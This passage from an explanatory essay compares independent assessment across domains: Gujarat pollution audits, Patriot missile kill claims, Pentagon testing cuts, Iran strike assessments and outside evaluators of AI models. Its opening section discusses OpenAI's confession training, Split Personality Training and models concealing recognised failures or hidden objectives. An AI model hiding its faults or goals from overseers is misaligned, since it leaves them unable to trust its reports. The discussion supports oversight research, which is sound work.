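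Confessions don't prevent misbehaviour, and OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept. A more basic objection is that the model is still judging its own work. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the confessing model has access to everything it computed while writing the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. But it also has the same blind spots. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Rewarding honesty can only remove a reason to hide failures the model already recognises. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer every question in the confession and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

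*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that the developer switches off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does its work, as it could if the two shared all their parameters. The reporter still relies on the underlying model's knowledge, so they still share blind spots. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions became more likely to admit to hidden objectives.

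An auditor can estimate how many faults a model fails to report by making random checks. Suppose a model confesses to a fault in 150 of 1,000 tasks. The auditor uses outside evidence to check 100 of the other 850, chosen at random, and finds unreported faults in five. That suggests about 42 of the 850 tasks have unreported faults, although with so few checks the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 95.

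## Who appoints, pays and can overrule the assessor

Spot checks and second judges work only if the checkers are willing to report what they find. An auditor who loses a client after every bad report has a reason to be lenient, even with good evidence and no work of their own to defend, and so does an official whose superior can cut their staff or dismiss them. Governments have tried to remove this incentive with rules on who appoints the assessor, who pays, and who can suppress the findings. The best evidence that such rules can work comes from an experiment in India.

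### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the smoke and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules allowed the regulator to disqualify an auditor for false reports and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the results unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

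Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. They chose about half of the factories at random for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers picked an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
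3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, whose auditors had no reason to expect a check. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limits.

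| | Factory hired the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat readings | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Inflation ratio | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The reform removed 81% of the false reports of compliance. These figures also give a minimum for the false-pass rate (F). At factories that hired their own auditors, 44.3% of the readings really broke the limits, and auditors must have passed at least 65% of those readings to produce a gap of 28.8 points. Under the reform, the minimum is 14%.

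The auditors hired by the factories they inspected reported false readings deliberately. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat readings, only 19% fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. Faulty instruments would have scattered the results in both directions instead of bunching them just under the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

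More truthful reports led the factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group received all of the changes. The bonus is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. The researchers present evidence that it improved accuracy further, but that evidence does not come from randomization. They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat readings, a factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor, and if auditors were not assigned at random, they could still win business through a reputation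 for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements will be tempted to invent them.

The evidence comes from one heavily industrial state, and the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. A permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy on all factories. The factories would still be paying, but no factory could withhold the money from an auditor who reported bad news.

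### The Patriot's falling success rate

The Patriot missile is a case in which the people responsible for a weapon also assessed it. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 80 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army tried to shoot many of them down with Patriots. On 15 February, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, President Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. Official figures then fell steadily:

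| Date | Official figure |
|---|---|
| February 1991 | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted (98%) |
| December 1991 | Success against over 80% in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | Success against 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel |
| April 1992, "high confidence" only | 25% of warheads destroyed |

Part of the fall reflects changing definitions. A Scud counted as intercepted could still explode on the ground, and the Army's early assessment also counted a warhead as a success if the Patriot had pushed it away from the defended area. But the evidence behind the figures was also weak. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* explains that the Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when the missile exploded near the target's predicted position. It could do so even when the explosion was up to six times too far away.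 At least 45% of the 158 Patriots went after debris or false targets.

Nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices carried out the postwar assessment with staff from Raytheon. The Army paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. Involving the company made sense because it knew the system better than anyone, but both the programme office and Raytheon stood to gain from a high score.

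Congress asked its own agencies to examine the Army's assessment of the Patriot missile. In April 1992 the General Accounting Office (GAO) testified that the two main documents behind the Army's claim of about 70% success did not support it. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls. In several cases, Patriot operators had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles, much as the bomber gunners over Lille had overcounted the German fighters they shot down. The officer in charge of the spreadsheet said he never meant it as an analysis of performance.

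The other document was a draft study of damage on the ground. It assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage from an explosion, although some units had not looked for any. One engineer did the fieldwork in 24 days, arriving days or weeks after each impact, often after troops had filled in the crater. One photograph of a "disabled warhead" actually showed a fuel tank.

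Hildreth (1992), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reached a similar view in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*. He wrote that if the Army handled gaps and contradictions in its data consistently, it arguably did so by settling them in favour of a kill. In about a fifth of the claimed kills, the warhead could have fallen in open or thinly populated country and exploded without witnesses. Hildreth did not estimate how well the Patriot had worked, and he allowed that better data might prove the Army right.

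By September, GAO had examined the kills in which the Army had high confidence. It found strong evidence, such as a Scud recovered with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9%, and weaker evidence for another 16%. Both figures are probably shares of all the warheads the Patriots engaged, because they add up to the Army's 25%, but GAO's published summary describes the denominator in two ways. Nine percent of 47 engagements is about four.

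### The argument over the videotapes

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had started the dispute by studying television footage of the engagements. He and his colleague George Lewis found no convincing evidence that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead. In two cases a Patriot seemed to have hit a Scud, but the warhead then exploded on the ground.

Peter Zimmerman, an analyst who had cooperated with Raytheon, replied that a Scud could travel 35 metres between frames of an ordinary video camera, so a successful interception would look like a late explosion behind the target. Postol answered that the median miss was 600 metres, far too large for the gap between frames to explain. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) supported the critics of the tapes, reporting experts' warnings that footage from one camera cannot establish distance and that broadcasters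 might have spliced together different engagements. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos.

Six physicists later reviewed the technical arguments in *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). They concluded that the Army's scores and the tapes could not both be right. They found the objections to the video analysis "largely wanting" and thought the Army should have used the tapes. Zimmerman and two co-authors published a long rebuttal, *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999). One of the co-authors, Robert Stein, had been a Raytheon manager during the original dispute.

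Supporters of the Patriot also pointed to the limited damage in Israel. More than 30 Scuds had fallen in inhabited areas there, and Charles Zraket, a former head of the research organisation MITRE, argued that something must have prevented a catastrophe. Faulty Iraqi warheads could also explain the limited damage, since some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were duds. Stein argued that keeping Israel out of the war was a political success, however many warheads the Patriots destroyed.

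The evidence supports a low success rate but no exact figure. The Army had fitted no data recorders to the Patriot batteries, and later reviewers could not recover the missing data. They showed, largely from the Army's own documents, that the original percentages were unsupported. The House committee attributed the first false reports mainly to confusion, the misleading computer signal and poor searches of the ground, and did not accuse the Army of lying. It thought that Bush and General Schwarzkopf had probably not known that the claims were wrong.

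### The Pentagon's test office

Congress had already tried to prevent this kind of problem for new weapons. In 1983 it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic conditions. GAO had supported the idea. *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, a GAO report, warned that officials were giving test results too little weight because of pressure to keep programmes moving, and that reports to Congress left out weaknesses. A separate GAO study suggested that some tests might have been poor because the people who ran them reported to the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

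The president nominates the new office's director, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so the secretary can't keep an unwelcome finding from Congress. But the director can't stop a weapon from going into production.

Formal independence did not guarantee good work. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) judged the office's oversight of tests for six weapons inadequate and found that it had little effect on major production decisions.

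On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also ended its contractor support, placed its senior civilian leaders on leave and named Carroll Quade, from the Navy's own test organisation, as acting head. It said that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowed weapons delivery and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

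Counts of the staff before the order vary. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts just before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. An August 2026 letter from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites the same audit but gives a fall from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the previous total at 94, including military staff. By any of these counts, the order removed more than 60% of the civilian posts.

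The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, although GAO found that several factors contributed. According to the letter, GAO also found that the remaining staff had to cover weapons outside their expertise and lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the office had also taken its public annual reports off its website by the end of July 2026.

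Hegseth's reasons for the cuts are less certain. Bertrand reports in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* (CNN, 2025) that in late April the office put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, on its oversight list, as the law required. Days later, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency asked the office for a meeting, and the cuts followed at the end of May. An unnamed defence official believed that the administration feared what independent tests of Golden Dome might find. Senator Jack Reed said the cuts appeared "retaliatory". The Pentagon's spokesman replied that they had "nothing to do with Golden Dome."

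The order of events is established, but the motive is an inference. The administration was cutting staff in many parts of the government, so the office might have lost posts anyway. The Pentagon said an internal review had recommended the cuts, and it could have strengthened its case by publishing that review. According to the two members of Congress, the Pentagon had still given no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026.

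The risk to oversight doesn't depend on the motive. The law protected the director's appointment and right to report, but it left the secretary free to remove most of the office's staff. Congress has since tried to close that gap by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties.

### The damage to Iran's nuclear sites

Intelligence agencies have even less protection, because they assess the results of operations that their superiors ordered. On 22 June 2025, American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Trump announced that the attack had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Two days later, CNN and *The New York Times* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had estimated, in a preliminary assessment, that the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months.

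The administration replied that the agency had low confidence in this early assessment. CIA director John Ratcliffe then said that new intelligence showed severe damage and that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at one to two years. As with the damaged tanks in Kosovo, some of the disagreement was over what to measure. A country may need years to replace a bombed building but only months to resume work elsewhere with surviving uranium and equipment. Nobody had inspected the underground halls when the agencies made their first estimates.

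On 22 August, Hegseth removed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials told reporters that Hegseth had lost confidence in him, but the Pentagon gave no detailed explanation. Critics in Congress connected the dismissal to the assessment. That is plausible, but on the same day Hegseth removed two senior Navy officers who had no known part in the assessment, and he had dismissed other commanders earlier in the year.

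Even if Hegseth had an unrelated reason, the dismissal could influence later assessments, because Kruse's successor can't be sure of the reason either and may conclude that contradicting the president is dangerous. A public explanation, or a fixed term that a secretary could end only for stated causes, would reduce that fear while still allowing the director to be removed.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

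AI developers normally decide who may test their models, what the testers may see and how much they may publish. In late 2026, two developers gave outsiders more freedom. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff members from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
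| Chosen by | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Can the company veto a report? | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| What can it remove? | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

The agreement with METR appears to give the assessors more freedom. Employee-like access lets them find problems that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. But a right to redact confidential information could cover much of what matters, since an unreleased model's dangerous behaviour may itself be confidential. A delay is harmless for a historical study but not for a warning about a model that the company releases in the meantime. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish than METR.

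Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their appointment, because a bank does not choose its examiners and can't send them away, whereas both AI companies entered these agreements voluntarily. Fees from national banks pay for most of the work of the American agency that examines them, but this matters less than it might seem because, as with Gujarat's central pool, a bank can't withhold its fee over a report it dislikes.

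METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator can depend on access as much as on a fee, because it cannot do its work without access. Working with both companies gives METR some protection, since losing one agreement would not end its work on the leading models. But a type of problem that METR tends to overlook could then be missed in the assessment of both.

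Assessors who work alongside a company's staff for months may also come to share their outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial while working closely with a client. But auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once their incentives changed, so bias from such ties can be reduced. Other organisations could check a random sample of METR's findings, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' readings.

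Illinois will go further by making assessment compulsory, so large AI developers will no longer be able to avoid it by declining to sign an agreement. Under a law that the state's governor signed in July 2026, they must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require this. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, but they failed because each factory could choose an auditor who would give it a good report. The Illinois audits could have the same weakness if developers hire and pay their own auditors, unless someone repeats a sample of the auditors' tests and can penalise those who overlook problems.

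### How much research does Claude lead?

An embedded assessor could usefully check one of Anthropic's own figures. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company published the result.

None of this shows that the figure is too high. Anthropic also has reasons to want either a high or a low figure, because rapid automation may impress investors but worry regulators. The formula for the reported rate, R = F + p(T − F), offers a partial check. In it, p is the true share of work led by Claude, and T and F are the shares of Claude-led and human-led work that the raters attribute to Claude. As long as the raters do better than chance, F can't exceed the reported rate, which was below 1% in February.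 If F was still below 1% in August, Claude led at least 25% of the work. For the true share to have been only half the reported one, F would have had to rise to about 15%.

Such a rise is possible because in February there was probably little work that a rater could mistake for Claude's, but by August people and models may have worked together on many more projects, leaving the raters with more doubtful cases. Li also found, in a study of programming agents, that judges' error rates can change when more capable agents do the work. If the raters instead missed work that Claude had led, the true share would be above 26%.

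METR's staff could settle much of this by drawing 200 projects at random, reading the records and asking the researchers who chose the experiments and interpreted the results. If the projects were of similar size, the sample would give Claude's share to within about six percentage points. The staff would first have to decide what "led" means, since a person who approves every plan might still count as the leader. METR, not Anthropic, would have to pick the projects, and it would have to be free to publish the result.
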